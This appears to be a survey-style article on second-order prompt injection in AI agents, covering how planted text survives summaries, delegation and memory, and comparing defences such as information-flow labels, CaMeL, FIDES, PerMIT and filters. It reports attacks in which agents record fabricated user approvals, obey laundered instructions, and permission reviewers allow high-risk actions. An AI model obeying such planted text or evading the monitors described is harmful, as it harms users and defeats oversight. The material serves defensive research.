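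The agent's caution can survive compaction and protect it. In a further test, the agent gave a thorough, reasoned refusal in every conversation. The false approval still usually entered the summary, but the agent ran the program in only one of 40 trials with planted text. The summarising model could use the tool results in the conversation to test a claim that the agent had checked a file, but nothing in the conversation could disprove a claim that the user had approved something.

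Apart from the live runs, Dabirsiaghi used synthetic conversations and tested selected components of each harness with an agent he had built himself. Only OpenAI models ran the program. Claude Opus 5 refused to write the summary in 10 of 18 attempts. The program was harmless, and a version meant to steal credentials never ran, even after a false approval had entered the summary. Dabirsiaghi works for Pixee, a security company with an interest in such findings, but he has published his code and data so that others can repeat the tests.

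### Repairing the summary

The easiest repair is to alter imitation labels before flattening the conversation. The drop to 6% suggests this would remove most of the effect, though Dabirsiaghi did not test it. He reported the flaw to the developers of all five affected harnesses.

He tested a check that runs after the summary is finished. The harness still holds the user's real messages, so a program can compare each statement the summary attributes to the user with those messages and with the untrusted text. If the statement more closely resembles the untrusted text, the program marks it as unattributed. At the recommended setting, this caught 77% of the false attributions but also marked 2% of 324 legitimate statements as unattributed. A stricter setting caught 82% but marked 9% of the legitimate statements. Requiring an exact match with the user's words was useless because good summaries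 paraphrase, so at least 72% of the legitimate statements were marked as unattributed.

An instruction to the summarising model helped less. Gemini CLI has a rule against following commands found in the conversation history, and Dabirsiaghi applied it to flattened conversations, which Gemini CLI does not use. False attributions fell from 53% to 46% with Anthropic's model, a reduction of about 13%, and from 83% to 62% with OpenAI's, a reduction of about 25%. With a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, they fell from 86% to 60%, a reduction of about 30% that his headline range of 13–25% leaves out. A model can follow such a rule and still record the false approval, because a summary is meant to include what the user wants.

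The 77% may not hold against an attacker who knows about the check. Dabirsiaghi expects planted text written in the user's style would often get past it. The legitimate statements in his test also came from only four sessions.

Another approach is to keep the summary out of decisions about permission. Some systems have a separate authoriser, which works out from the user's request what the agent may do. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) shows that an authoriser working from a summary can permit a payment to the attacker's account if the summary mentions that account. The paper proposes giving the authoriser only the user's own messages, which the system authenticates on arrival and carries unchanged through compaction. The agent still reads the summary, so a false approval in it might mislead the agent without changing what it is allowed to do.

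To make agents more reliable, the method in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) removes summary entries without an identifiable source at every compaction. But an entry can have a source that doesn't deserve trust. A stranger's web page would count as a source like any other tool result, so an accurate summary of a hostile instruction on that page could stay in the summary.

### How tool output becomes a user or system message

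Compaction is one of several ways a harness builds new input from old text. Developers train models to give most weight to system messages, less to user messages and least to tool output. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "instruction privilege escalation" for cases where a harness presents text at a higher privilege level than it first had.

Delegation is the clearest example. The main agent reads a file, whose contents enter its input as tool output, and then hands part of the job to a helper, called a subagent. The harness opens a new conversation and delivers the task to the subagent as a user message, although the words may have come from the file. Saved goals and scheduled tasks can have the same effect, because the agent writes a prompt that the harness later delivers as a user message. Text can even reach the system level if it becomes part of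 a new subagent's definition, which the harness loads as system instructions.

He and colleagues tested six coding harnesses with 13 harmful objectives, such as stealing credentials or deleting a database. They first tried three known attacks that left the planted text at the tool level, then attacks through delegation. They allowed up to ten attempts in each case. Three of the harnesses offer automatic permission review, in which a second model compares each proposed action with what the user seems to want.

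| Harness | Objectives reached by the best tool-level attack | Success per attempt with delegation | The same, with permission review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0 of 13 | 31.7% | 37.1% |
| Codex | 0 of 13 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI | 7 of 13 | 61.7% | Not available |
| Qwen Code | 1 of 13 | 61.7% | 59.1% |
| Kimi | 0 of 13 | 64.9% | Not available |
| OpenCode | 1 of 13 | 72.5% | Not available |

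Attacks through delegation achieved all 13 objectives on every harness within the ten attempts, with or without review. Once the text became a user message, the attack succeeded in 97.3% of cases on average. That figure excludes attempts in which the main agent never passed the text on, which is why Claude Code's rate per attempt is much lower.

Permission review failed because the reviewer relied on the same false role. In one Codex test, it rated an action as high risk but allowed it, citing explicit user approval. The main agent, not the user, had written that approval after reading the attacker's file.

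The delegation tests do not isolate the effect of the role, because a helper also starts without the main agent's earlier reading and suspicions. To separate these effects, the researchers would have had to give a fresh helper the same text as tool output. Their test of saved goals in Codex offers some support for the role explanation, because a saved goal returns to the ongoing work as a user message, and this method also reached all 13 objectives.

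Planted text had considerable but not unlimited influence when it was placed in a helper's system instructions. When those instructions stated the harmful behaviour openly, the attack worked in 55 of 117 combinations of objective, harness and permission setting, and never in Claude Code. When they did not show the behaviour directly, the attack worked in every combination.

*What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) maps where 12 harnesses get their input. It lists 282 confirmed sources, of which 183 enter as system messages and only 30 as tool output. A project's instruction file enters as a user message in Codex and Claude Code, but as a system message in Cline and OpenClaw. Some harnesses also add file names or recent commit messages to the system or user messages, so a stranger's words can get a higher role than tool output without the agent choosing to read them.

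Li and colleagues counted 1,761 routes by which text could move to a source with a higher role or a longer life. In tests with GPT-5.5, a harmless planted instruction travelled along 58% of these routes and later changed the agent's behaviour. The count measures weak points in the software and gives little indication of how likely an attack is in ordinary use. They want developers to publish a "context manifest" that lists every source and its role. Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline have released new versions in response to the findings.

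### Is the fault in the model or in the harness?

The best evidence that the harness is at fault is that the same models gave opposite results when it passed them the conversation differently. In one series of tests with pi, models from three companies also recorded false approvals at nearly the same rate, between 67% and 69%. In the delegation attacks, the harness supplied the wrong roles, and the helper and the permission reviewer mostly respected them.

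Models can also misjudge the role of text that is labelled correctly. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained simple classifiers to estimate from a model's internal activity which role it assigned to each piece of text. In one conversation, passages that sounded like the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning, even when they were labelled as the user's. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% when the classifiers measured the least role confusion to 70% when they measured the most.

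The newest model in that study was GPT-5. He et al. tried the same kind of imitation on newer models, and it failed completely in five of the six harnesses but achieved four objectives in the sixth, Gemini CLI. Newer models may have become better at telling who is speaking, or they may only recognise a published attack. Ye et al. consider this distinction critical, because recognising known attacks gives little protection against new ones.

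The choice of summarising model also matters. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, studied the opposite failure, in which compaction removes a genuine rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. Seven models never broke rules while the rules were in view, but did so in 30% of cases after compaction. In tests that paired different summarisers and agents, agents broke the rules in 7% to 13% of cases when working from GLM-5.1's summaries, and in 33% to 93% when working from summaries by DeepSeek or Claude models. The harness also affected the results, because it did not compact the system message, so rules placed there survived.

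Even a perfect model cannot attribute text correctly if the harness discards roles, and a harness that keeps them still depends on the model's judgement. Keeping roles during compaction is also not enough by itself. Codex, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code all kept them, and none recorded a false approval in Dabirsiaghi's tests, but He and colleagues reached all 13 objectives on each of them through delegation.

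## Can labels that follow information close the gap?

A harness rebuilds the model's input constantly, so a role that exists only in that input is easy to lose. It is more durable to store a trust level with each piece of information, outside the model, and have ordinary software check it before the agent does anything consequential. Security researchers call this information-flow control. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) defines it by four parts: a set of labels, an order among them, a function that assigns a label to each item, and a check that runs before information moves. Perl's taint mode is a simple version with two labels.

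### Levels, inheritance and the gate

Information-flow control can protect secrets from people who shouldn't see them, and it can protect important actions from untrustworthy information. Second-order prompt injection mainly calls for the latter. Suppose that a project has three levels of trust: 3 for its maintainers, 2 for its reviewed files and 1 for outsiders. An item *d* that draws on several sources takes the lowest level among them:

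level(*d*) = min(level(*s*₁), level(*s*₂), …, level(*s*ₙ))

A gate then allows an action *a* that depends on *d* only if

level(*d*) ≥ required(*a*)

In the project with the green heading, the visitor's ticket has level 1, so the daily summary's line about the heading also has level 1. If editing the site requires level 2, the gate stops the maintenance agent, even though the triage agent wrote the summary.

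The gate has to check the details of an action as well as the reason for it. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a supplier's invoice that contains both a malicious instruction and an attacker's account number. An agent could ignore the instruction and still send the money to the attacker, because the user asked it to pay the invoice.

### One session, three notes

The amount of useful work the gate blocks depends on how finely the system tracks sources. In this invented example, a maintainer asks an agent to publish the installation guide every Friday. The agent also reads a repository file with an instruction to check the guide's links before publishing, and an outside web page on readable design with advice to use dark headings. It then writes three notes for later sessions.

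Under session-level tracking, every note takes the lowest level of anything the agent read in the session. Under item-level tracking, each note takes the lowest level among its own sources.

| Note | Sources | Session-level label | Item-level label | Later action and the level it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the guide on Fridays | Maintainer's request | 1 | 3 | Publish the guide (3) |
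| Check the links before Friday's publication | Maintainer's request, repository file | 1 | 2 | Run the link checker (2) |
| Dark headings are easier to read | Web page | 1 | 1 | Change the headings (2) |

Session-level tracking blocks all three actions, including the publication the maintainer asked for. Item-level tracking blocks only the change to the headings. That is also a loss, because the advice was good, but the gate cannot distinguish it from a stranger's arbitrary preference for green.

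In *AgentKernel*, a proposal for an operating system for agents, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) make the same comparison but also track secrecy. Their example session contains a user's preference, a private email and an excerpt from a public web page. If every item inherits the lowest trust and highest secrecy in the session, even the harmless preference becomes untrusted and secret. They conclude that session-level tracking is sound, meaning it never gives an item more trust than its sources justify, but unusable in practice.

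Item-level tracking is usable, but it depends on knowing where each note came from. AgentKernel divides the conversation into segments with known sources and works out which segments support each note. It then looks for the least restrictive label that fits.

An attacker can target this matching step. If the web page in the example claimed that the maintainer wanted the guide published daily, the system might match a note about daily publication to the maintainer's request and give it level 3. In Dabirsiaghi's tests, false approvals got into summaries in a similar way. Zou and colleagues accept this risk and rely on separate limits on what each tool can do. They support the design with a security argument rather than a measurement of how often the matching goes wrong.

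### CaMeL and FIDES

Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, reduce the need for such matching by controlling what the planning model reads. Both address the problem that a model's whole input counts as a source for everything it writes. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that the label on that input can quickly become too restrictive for the agent to do anything useful.

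Both designs build on Simon Willison's Dual LLM pattern. One model plans the work and can call tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. The planning model handles the text only as a named variable and never reads it, so a web page can't change its plan.

In CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, the planning model turns the user's request into a program before the system reads any untrusted material. According to Girrens and Wang, each value in the program carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool has its own policy for checking that record. A policy can therefore express more than an order of levels. For instance, it can require that a payment address come from the company's directory. But the protection depends on somebody writing every policy correctly.

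*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that gives the planner more freedom. FIDES hides a tool's result only when reading it would change the label on the planner's input. The planner can also ask the quarantined model for an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no, so the answer can carry little planted text.

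Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, where it stopped every attack when given suitable policies. With the policies in force, it completed on average 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1. With the policies switched off, its extra machinery made it 6.3% less useful than the basic agent. GPT-4o and o1 are now old, but FIDES enforces its policies with software that does not depend on a model's ability to spot an attack.

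Some tasks still require the planner to read the material. If a user asks an agent to complete today's items on a to-do list, the plan depends on what the list contains. The planner must either read the list and accept lower trust, or work from the few facts the quarantined model can pass on.

### What the two designs assume about stored data

FIDES labels information according to the tool that supplies it. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a search of a corporate database returns trusted information, while a search of the public web returns untrusted information. If an agent had copied a stranger's text into the database, a single label for the whole database would mark that text as trusted. A memory tool would have the same problem unless it stored a label with every note.

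*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes FIDES as erasing its labels at the end of each planner run. MemLineage instead attaches the label to the memory entry, so the label survives into later sessions. Ouyang and Hou suggest using the two systems together.

According to Louck's *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, CaMeL and FIDES both protect the path from a request to an action within one session. Neither design prevents a developer from storing labels for later, but adding an ordinary memory to either one without storing the labels reopens the route that second-order injection uses.

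### The price of labels that last

Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, extends the approach across several requests. The planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and software checks every flow of information in the plan. SPA stores results with their labels. When a later request needs a result, the planner receives only a description of it, such as "Acme invoice", and the actual content returns during execution with its original label. This works only if the description contains none of the stranger's words.

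AgentDojo resets the agent between tasks, so the researchers created AgentDojo-MQ, a version with linked requests. Under one standard attack, SPA with labels reduced the attack success rate to 0.0% on the original tests and 0.2% on the linked ones. The labels also blocked much legitimate work.

| Test | Ordinary tasks completed without label checks | With label checks |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, single requests | 53.0% | 29.0% |
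| AgentDojo-MQ, linked requests | 62.5% | 35.3% |

In both cases, the agent failed over 40% of the tasks it could otherwise complete. Most of the loss came from the gate, which rejected plans that used outside information in important actions. Paying an invoice, for example, normally requires an account number that somebody else supplied. Failed retrieval explains little of the loss, since the agent still found a stored result in 89.9% of the cases where it needed one, compared with 95.4% without labels.

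SPA also rejects a request outright if its plan fails the check. The planner gets no second attempt, because it could learn to evade the check through repeated attempts. The 6.3% loss that Costa and colleagues measured for FIDES is not comparable, because they had switched the policy checks off.

### Ranking sources by trust

A memory system can also use trust levels to choose between conflicting claims. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, this kind of ranking kept out a planted claim even when a trusted tool repeated it, as long as the claim kept the rank of its original source. The study's formula shows why this works and what the trade-off is.

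The system gives each report a reliability *r* between 0 and 1:

*r* = min(rank of the source, confidence of the wording)

Confident wording can't raise a report above the rank of its source. This matters because the attacker controls the wording, and planted claims written in an authoritative style received a confidence of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hesitant ones.

When two values compete, each new report multiplies the odds of the value it supports by *r* / (1 − *r*), where *r* is the source's rank. Each time a source ranked 0.2 repeats a claim, the odds of that claim fall to a quarter of what they were. This is why 50 false reports could not outweigh four trusted ones, though ten were enough to win a simple majority vote. A report has no effect at a rank of 0.5, and repetition helps the attacker at higher ranks. In the simulations, the defence held for ranks up to 0.5 and failed above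 about 0.55.

Under the same arithmetic, a truthful source with a low rank can lower the probability the system assigns to its claim by repeating it. When true corrections came from a source ranked 0.3, the system's accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average, and to 21% where the evidence was noisiest.

The study's author simulated the tracking instead of building it, and gave every source its correct rank. The defence's success against the repeated claim therefore shows what correct tracking would achieve, but not whether a real system could follow a claim through a summary or another company's tool.

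### What has been proved about origin

Louck asks which kinds of defence can withstand laundering. He calls a defence malleable if an attacker can raise an item's authority by having the agent summarise it, having a trusted tool repeat it, or planting several copies that seem to confirm one another.

In his own design, a monitor records each item's origin when it enters memory, based on the channel it came through and never on its wording. Anything derived from outside text still cannot authorise an action, and a tool's output counts as untrusted if any of its inputs were. The authority of outside text can rise only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the relevant value or the user approves that exact action.

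Louck described this system formally and had a program check every state it could reach, with three memory slots, up to two sessions and a requirement of two confirmations. The checks established three results for this small model:

- A gate that relies on an item's content, or on a record of derivation that rewording can erase, lets an attack through.
- If the monitor doesn't record origin at the time of writing, an attack can also succeed.
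- With his full set of rules, none of the 3,270 reachable states breaks the security condition.

Another computer check showed that no single step can take the system from a safe state to an unsafe one. Louck argues by hand that this holds for memories of any size. All the results depend on the monitor identifying every origin correctly.

He also tested the design on eight models. Without a defence, direct attacks succeeded in 84% of cases and laundered ones in 68%. With the design in place, both figures fell to 0%, and the agent still carried out every legitimate action that had the required confirmations. Legitimate actions without those confirmations always needed the user's approval. The 0% is weaker evidence than it appears, because the test supplied correct origins, and the rules exclude the attacks whenever the origins are correct.

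### PerMIT's stricter boundary

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trusts even less at the start, treating only text that the user types as trusted and the output of every tool as untrusted. The agent receives untrusted memories as handles that reveal nothing about their content. Before releasing the content or using it in a sensitive tool, the system must display the exact text at a confirmation gate, where a person or another model accepts or rejects it.

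The researchers prove two properties. Action Integrity means that every value reaching a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or something the user approved, character for character, for that tool. Reasoning Integrity compares two runs in which the user types the same things and all random choices match, but the untrusted material may differ:

displays and decisions (run 1) = displays and decisions (run 2) ⟹ behaviour (run 1) = behaviour (run 2)

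Hostile text can therefore influence the agent only through what appears at the gate and what the reviewer decides there.

| | Louck's design | PerMIT |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusted at the start** | The user, and approved tools with trusted inputs | Only what the user types |
| **What the user's approval covers** | One specific action, once | Repeated use of the exact text with the named tool |
| **Influence on the agent's answers** | Not prevented | Only through the gate |
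| **What a computer checked** | All states of a small model, and the safety of each step | Proofs for runs of any length, for the single-user core |

PerMIT's proofs assume that labels reflect the true source, that nobody can alter stored items and that the gate displays them faithfully. Action Integrity also assumes that the user means to approve what they accept. The proof checker Lean 4 verified the core for a single user, but the arguments about memory shared between users have been worked out only on paper. Neither project's proofs can show that a company's harness follows the model.

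Jiang and colleagues observed no successful attacks with three kinds of automated reviewer on Trojan Hippo, a test of delayed memory attacks. Even when the gate accepted everything, only 0% to 10% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model, so much of the protection in these tests did not depend on good review decisions. With a reviewer that was always right, PerMIT scored higher than an undefended search system on ordinary memory tasks with four of seven models, but about ten percentage points lower with GPT-5.4. The two systems search memory differently, so these scores do not isolate the gate's effect on performance.

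### A disputed comparison with CaMeL and FIDES

In Louck's tests, a defence modelled on CaMeL and FIDES did not lower the attacks' success rates, which were 84% and 68% with or without it. Jiang and colleagues object that this version treated everything it retrieved from memory as trusted, so its failure does not show that every use of CaMeL, FIDES or similar controls would fail.

The objection is sound, because a gate that treats all memory as clean cannot block an attack that comes from memory. Louck states this assumption openly, and his result does show the risk of adding unlabelled memory to such a system. The SPA results are better evidence about information-flow control with stored labels.

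His test of a defence modelled on MemLineage is more informative. The defence stopped direct attacks, but 47% of laundered attacks succeeded because it treated items of unknown source as trusted. In a smaller test, a stricter version rejected such items. This cut the success rate of attacks through the agent's own summaries from 78% to 0%, but 74% of attacks through a trusted tool still worked. It also blocked every legitimate action whose source was unclear.

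### When the truth comes from an untrusted source

Even a perfectly accurate label describes only where a text came from. Karunanidhi (2026) stresses in *Utility Under Attack* that origin correlates with harm but is not the same thing. He tested this on his own memory system, Aegis, which ranks notes by a weighted sum of their similarity to the question, the trust level of their source and other factors.

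He planted 360 plainly worded false statements, about 1.2% of the notes, and asked 120 questions. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%. The trust ranking at its default setting made no measurable difference, and the reason is simple arithmetic. Trust can outweigh similarity only when the untrusted note's advantage in similarity is less than

weight of trust × difference in trust / weight of similarity

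At the default setting, this limit was 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175. The false statements reused the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32.

Karunanidhi then changed the weights to raise the limit to 0.544, and accuracy under attack recovered to 47.5%. In another test, where most of the untrusted notes were harmless but irrelevant, the new setting raised accuracy from 31.7% to 70.0%.

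The result reversed when he removed the false statements and marked the notes containing the true answers as untrusted. Accuracy fell from 85.8% without the trust ranking to 4.2% with it. The system retrieved none of the notes containing the evidence for the 120 questions. In nearly all cases the agent said it did not know, which is safer than a confident error but makes the memory useless.

This extreme case shows how an attacker could turn the defence against its owner by getting true information into the system through an untrusted channel. Karunanidhi suggests, but has not built, a version that limits the share of retrieved notes from untrusted sources, so that these notes can neither dominate the agent's input nor disappear from it.

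### What labels cannot settle

#### A compromised trusted source

A label based on the channel is only as reliable as the channel. In the Google ADK case, a monitor that relied on the account would have labelled adk-bot's comments as trusted. Preventing the attack would have required the triage agent's harness to attach the stranger's lower trust level to the comment, and GitHub to preserve it.

Louck tested what happens when an attacker controls some of the trusted sources that confirm a value. When two confirmations were required, the attack failed with one compromised source but succeeded in 67% of cases with two independent ones. Requiring three confirmations brought the success rate back to 0%. When the two compromised sources shared the same underlying supplier, the attack succeeded in 67% of cases if the monitor counted them separately and in none if it treated them as connected. An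 organisation therefore needs to know which of its sources depend on one another, but suppliers may not disclose this.

#### A mistaken approval

Every practical system needs some way to let outside information affect what an agent does, because otherwise the agent could never pay an invoice. Attackers can target the approval that allows this. PerMIT's guarantee covers whatever the user approved, even if approving it was a mistake.

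An approval can also remain valid after the reason for it no longer applies. In PerMIT, the approval of a value for a tool doesn't depend on the task, the date or the other details of the action. A user might approve an account number for a small refund and, separately, a large amount for a different invoice. The agent could later combine the two in one payment without asking again. Louck's single-use approvals prevent this, but users have to answer more requests.

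Jiang and colleagues also propose pooling approvals, so that a shared memory becomes available without further checks once enough people have accepted it. In one illustrative setting, they calculate that a planted item would pass in less than 0.9% of attempts. The figure depends on how often reviewers are assumed to catch hostile text, and the risk rises when reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, which is a particular concern if many of them are copies of one model.

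#### Sources that cannot be separated

Some text depends on everything the model has read. A recommendation might combine a maintainer's goal, a test result and a stranger's comment in a single sentence, and no part of the sentence comes from only one of them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists as an unsolved challenge how to choose which parts of a model's input to label separately.

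Splitting a hostile value into pieces makes this even harder. Louck acknowledges that an agent could reason its way to an account number from several untrusted fragments, and that his monitor might not connect the number to those fragments. PerMIT hides the fragments from the agent until someone approves them, but the agent can combine them afterwards.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing fixed labels with estimates of how much each source contributed to an output. It also suggests less restrictive labels for material with a verified author, such as signed documentation. With estimates, a gate could block fewer useful actions, but it would still need a cutoff for deciding what to block, and an attacker could try to stay just under it.

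## Which filters, approvals and permissions help?

Few agents track where text came from once it has been summarized or saved to memory, so most developers rely on simpler measures. Filters can reject planted text when the agent saves it or reads it back. Storage rules can limit how long the text lasts, and permissions and approvals can block the action it is meant to trigger. In the four-stage scheme from XSPI-Bench, filtering text as it is saved interrupts persistence, filtering it as it is read interrupts incorporation, and most permissions and approvals interrupt activation.

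### Filters at writing

A filter, or guardrail, is often a second model that classifies text as safe or suspicious. Xie and colleagues ran four openly available filters on their stored attacks, once when the text arrived and again when it returned in a later session. The second test covered only text the agent had stored and reloaded. The table gives the percentage of attacks detected.

| Filter | On arrival | On return |
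|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 14.8 | 36.2 |
| Prompt-Guard-86M | 3.7 | 15.3 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Llama Guard's low score is unsurprising because it is a general filter for harmful content, but the other three filters are meant to detect prompt injection. The test left out stronger filters such as PromptArmor, which uses a model with 70 billion parameters. It also left out DataFilter and CommandSans.

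Dash and colleagues tested those three, along with PIGuard, on text meant to poison an agent's memory. PromptArmor did best, detecting 67.7% of attacks and wrongly flagging 1% of harmless text. It caught 84.4% of the attacks that contained explicit instructions, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or past experience. CommandSans detected 52.3% of attacks but flagged 45% of harmless text, which would make it unusable in practice. Adapting the filters to memory poisoning helped little, and it lowered PromptArmor's detection rate to 61.6%.

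Filters can miss planted text that makes false claims without giving instructions. Karunanidhi's memory system, Aegis, screens each new entry in four steps, which caught 83.2% of indirect injections in one test. But it rejected none of the 360 false statements he planted, because they contained only factual errors. To reject them, a filter would need the correct facts to check them against. The result is more credible because it reflects badly on his own company's product.

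Checks designed for memory can do better. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared defences on 1,227 cases with ten models. It separated three kinds of attack: those that need only one harmful note, those that spread the harm over several innocent-looking notes, and those whose notes have no effect until a particular situation arises. The table shows how often the agent gave the attacker's answer, in per cent.

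| Defence | Where it acts | All cases | One note | Several notes | Dormant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62.6 | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 |
| Consistency check | Writing | 20.1 | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 |
| Model as judge | Writing | 17.8 | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 |
| Ranking by source reliability | Reading | 52.4 | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 |
| Combination | Both | 10.7 | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 |

The consistency check nearly eliminated the simplest attacks but let through more of the others, because each of their notes looked harmless when the agent stored it. Ranking by source did little against attacks that used a single note but worked well against those that used several, probably because they fail if even one note is not retrieved. Together, the two defenses let about one attack in nine succeed, and accuracy on clean tasks fell by less than one percentage point.

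These results are hard to reconcile with the first table. Prompt-Guard-86M detected only 3.7% of arriving attacks in XSPI-Bench, but in MemPoison it reduced the attacker's success rate from 62.6% to 27.7%. The two tests use different cases and may also use different thresholds for raising an alarm. A developer therefore can't assume that a filter's score on one test will hold for another agent.

Storing less also reduces the risk. Dash and colleagues tested two systems running the same model and found that planted text entered memory in 34.3% of cases on OpenClaw and 66.7% on Hermes, which saves notes more readily. For plausible false facts, the rates were 8.3% and 64.5%. The systems differ in other ways too, so their rules for saving notes may not explain the whole gap, but the results support the advice to define narrowly what an agent may save.

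### Filters that watch the wrong channel

A filter can also fail because the text never passes through it. Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, put a unique marker in each planted instruction and traced it through a chain of tools and agents. The benchmark, published in March 2026, has 950 runs with five models and four defences:

- a keyword filter on what the agent writes to memory
- a second model that inspects the agent's outgoing queries
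- markers around outside documents, to separate them from instructions
- all three together

Each defence failed on at least one input channel. The query inspector checked what the agent sent out, so it missed hostile text that arrived in a tool's response. The keyword filter checked the agent's own notes, so it missed text already in memory when the session began. The attacker didn't need to know about the defence in either case.

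The keyword filter stopped every attack in a small test where one agent read a PDF and left a note for another. But when the attack text came from a web page and followed the same kind of route, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek obeyed it in every run with any of the four defences. Wang's explanation about text already in memory does not account for that failure.

Wang also reports a tentative finding about models with no added filter. When Claude Haiku 4.5 read the PDF and wrote the note, the planted instruction never reached the note. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the note and Haiku read it, Haiku carried out the instruction in two of three runs. Wang suggests that Claude's caution works when the model writes a note but not when it reads one.

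The evidence about writing is fairly good, since two Claude models also kept the marker out of memory in all 40 runs with web pages. The evidence about reading is very weak, because the 95% confidence interval for two successes in three runs is 21% to 94% and another part of the benchmark suggests the opposite. In that part, Haiku read memory that already contained hostile text and never obeyed it in 20 runs. Wang calls the finding a hypothesis and notes that the benchmark uses only one type of task, summarising material and emailing the result.

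### Looking after stored notes

Once a note is in memory, most systems don't check it again. In *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) survey 142 studies on the security of AI-assisted programming. They recommend four safeguards that databases and file systems already use: expiry, version history, rollback and integrity checks. Support for using these measures in agent memory comes mainly from recommendations.

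With expiry, the harness deletes a note after a set period unless somebody renews it. If the request for a green heading had become a lasting note, expiry would have limited how long it could affect the site. The harness has to store the date separately from the text because an agent may drop the date, as happened with the supplier's payment details in MemSecBench. The agent also shouldn't be able to renew a note by itself, since planted text can include a request to renew it.

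*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a related idea, in which each note has a trust score that falls with age. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidate notes, so no notes remained whose scores could fall. With Gemini-2.0-Flash, it accepted 82 notes with a perfect score, and 54 of them were poisoned. A later filter at the usual threshold would not have removed any of these. The test therefore provides little evidence about ageing, but it shows that a model's confidence is a poor measure of whether a note is safe.

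A version history records each note's text before and after every change, and which session made the change. This would help an investigator who discovers in October that a planted note has been redirecting invoices since July. The investigator could then roll the memory back to its state before the note appeared, but this would also discard legitimate notes written since then, unless the system can reverse individual changes. Jha and colleagues warn that no method can yet guarantee that a deleted entry's influence is gone, especially if the agent has passed the entry to others.

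Integrity checks detect changes to a stored note. In a common method, digital signatures, the writer uses a private key to compute a signature from the text, and anyone with the matching public key can check it:

*s* = sign(private key, text)

verify(public key, text, *s*) = valid or invalid

If somebody without the private key changes the text, the check fails. The check could have exposed the rewritten memory files in Cisco's demonstration, provided the installation script had no access to the key.

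A valid signature shows only that the text has not changed since the holder of the key signed it. In the green-heading project, the triage agent would sign its own summary, including the visitor's request, and the signature would be valid because the agent did write the summary. Signing can make laundering more convincing if a later agent treats a valid signature as evidence that the content is safe.

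### Filters at reading

A filter that checks notes as the agent retrieves them can catch bad notes that got past earlier checks, but it can also drop harmless ones. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured this effect without any attacks. An agent answered 255 questions about five long conversations, three times with each defence. The filter checked the ten notes retrieved for each question and dropped 2.2% of all notes, so 14.9% of questions lost at least one. An independent check of 50 dropped notes found that only two had been dropped for a good reason.

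The agent's accuracy did not measurably fall, though the test could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. Running all the defences together used 4.5% more tokens. The check applied when notes were written blocked only 0.4% of conversation turns. Its input included the whole turn and identified the speaker, whereas the filter applied when notes were read received only a short note, and reassessed it each time it came up. The two checks also used different instructions, so the experiment can't show that the stage alone caused the difference.

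Filters can reduce success on ordinary tasks far more in other settings. Bhowmik cites an AgentDojo result in which an injection detector's false alarms cut GPT-4o's success on such tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%.

### Google's reference design

Permissions limit what an agent can do even if every filter fails. In August 2026, two weeks after Pillar Security published its findings about the ADK repository, Google released a reference design for agents built with the same toolkit. Saboo and Dong (2026), in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, describe a customer service agent that calculates refunds and records them in a database. They assume an attacker may deceive the model, so they put the limits outside it.

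Each agent has its own account and signing key. The database accepts a change only if the agent has signed it, and a separate program keeps checking the stored records. This protects stored data from edits by anyone without the key, but not from a deceived agent that signs a false refund.

Any program the agent writes runs in an isolated environment with no network access, little memory and a five-second time limit. A hostile program can still start, but it can't send stolen data over the network.

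A gateway applies fixed rules before text reaches the model, which interrupts incorporation, and again before the database changes, which interrupts activation. For example, a rule can stop any refund larger than the order. The gateway is the strongest part of the design against second-order injection because a limit on refunds applies wherever the request came from. But it only works for actions the company can describe in advance, and a refund of the right amount to the wrong person would need another rule.

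The article includes a working demonstration but no measured success rates. In its example, a customer types the attack directly to the agent, so the example does not test text that arrives through another agent. Google sells the cloud services it recommends for running the design.

### Permissions for a chain of agents

Separate accounts matter most when one agent can start another. Here is how the usual advice on permissions and supervision would apply to the green-heading project.

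| Measure | Example | Stage it interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate accounts** | The triage agent's account has no maintainer role, so its comments cannot start the maintenance agent. | Incorporation |
| **Narrow credentials** | The maintenance agent gets a short-lived token that can edit the guide but not the welcome page. | Activation |
| **Read-only settings** | The triage agent can read the project's instruction files but not change them. | Persistence |
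| **Supervised execution** | A maintainer watches the agent and approves each edit before it happens. | Activation |
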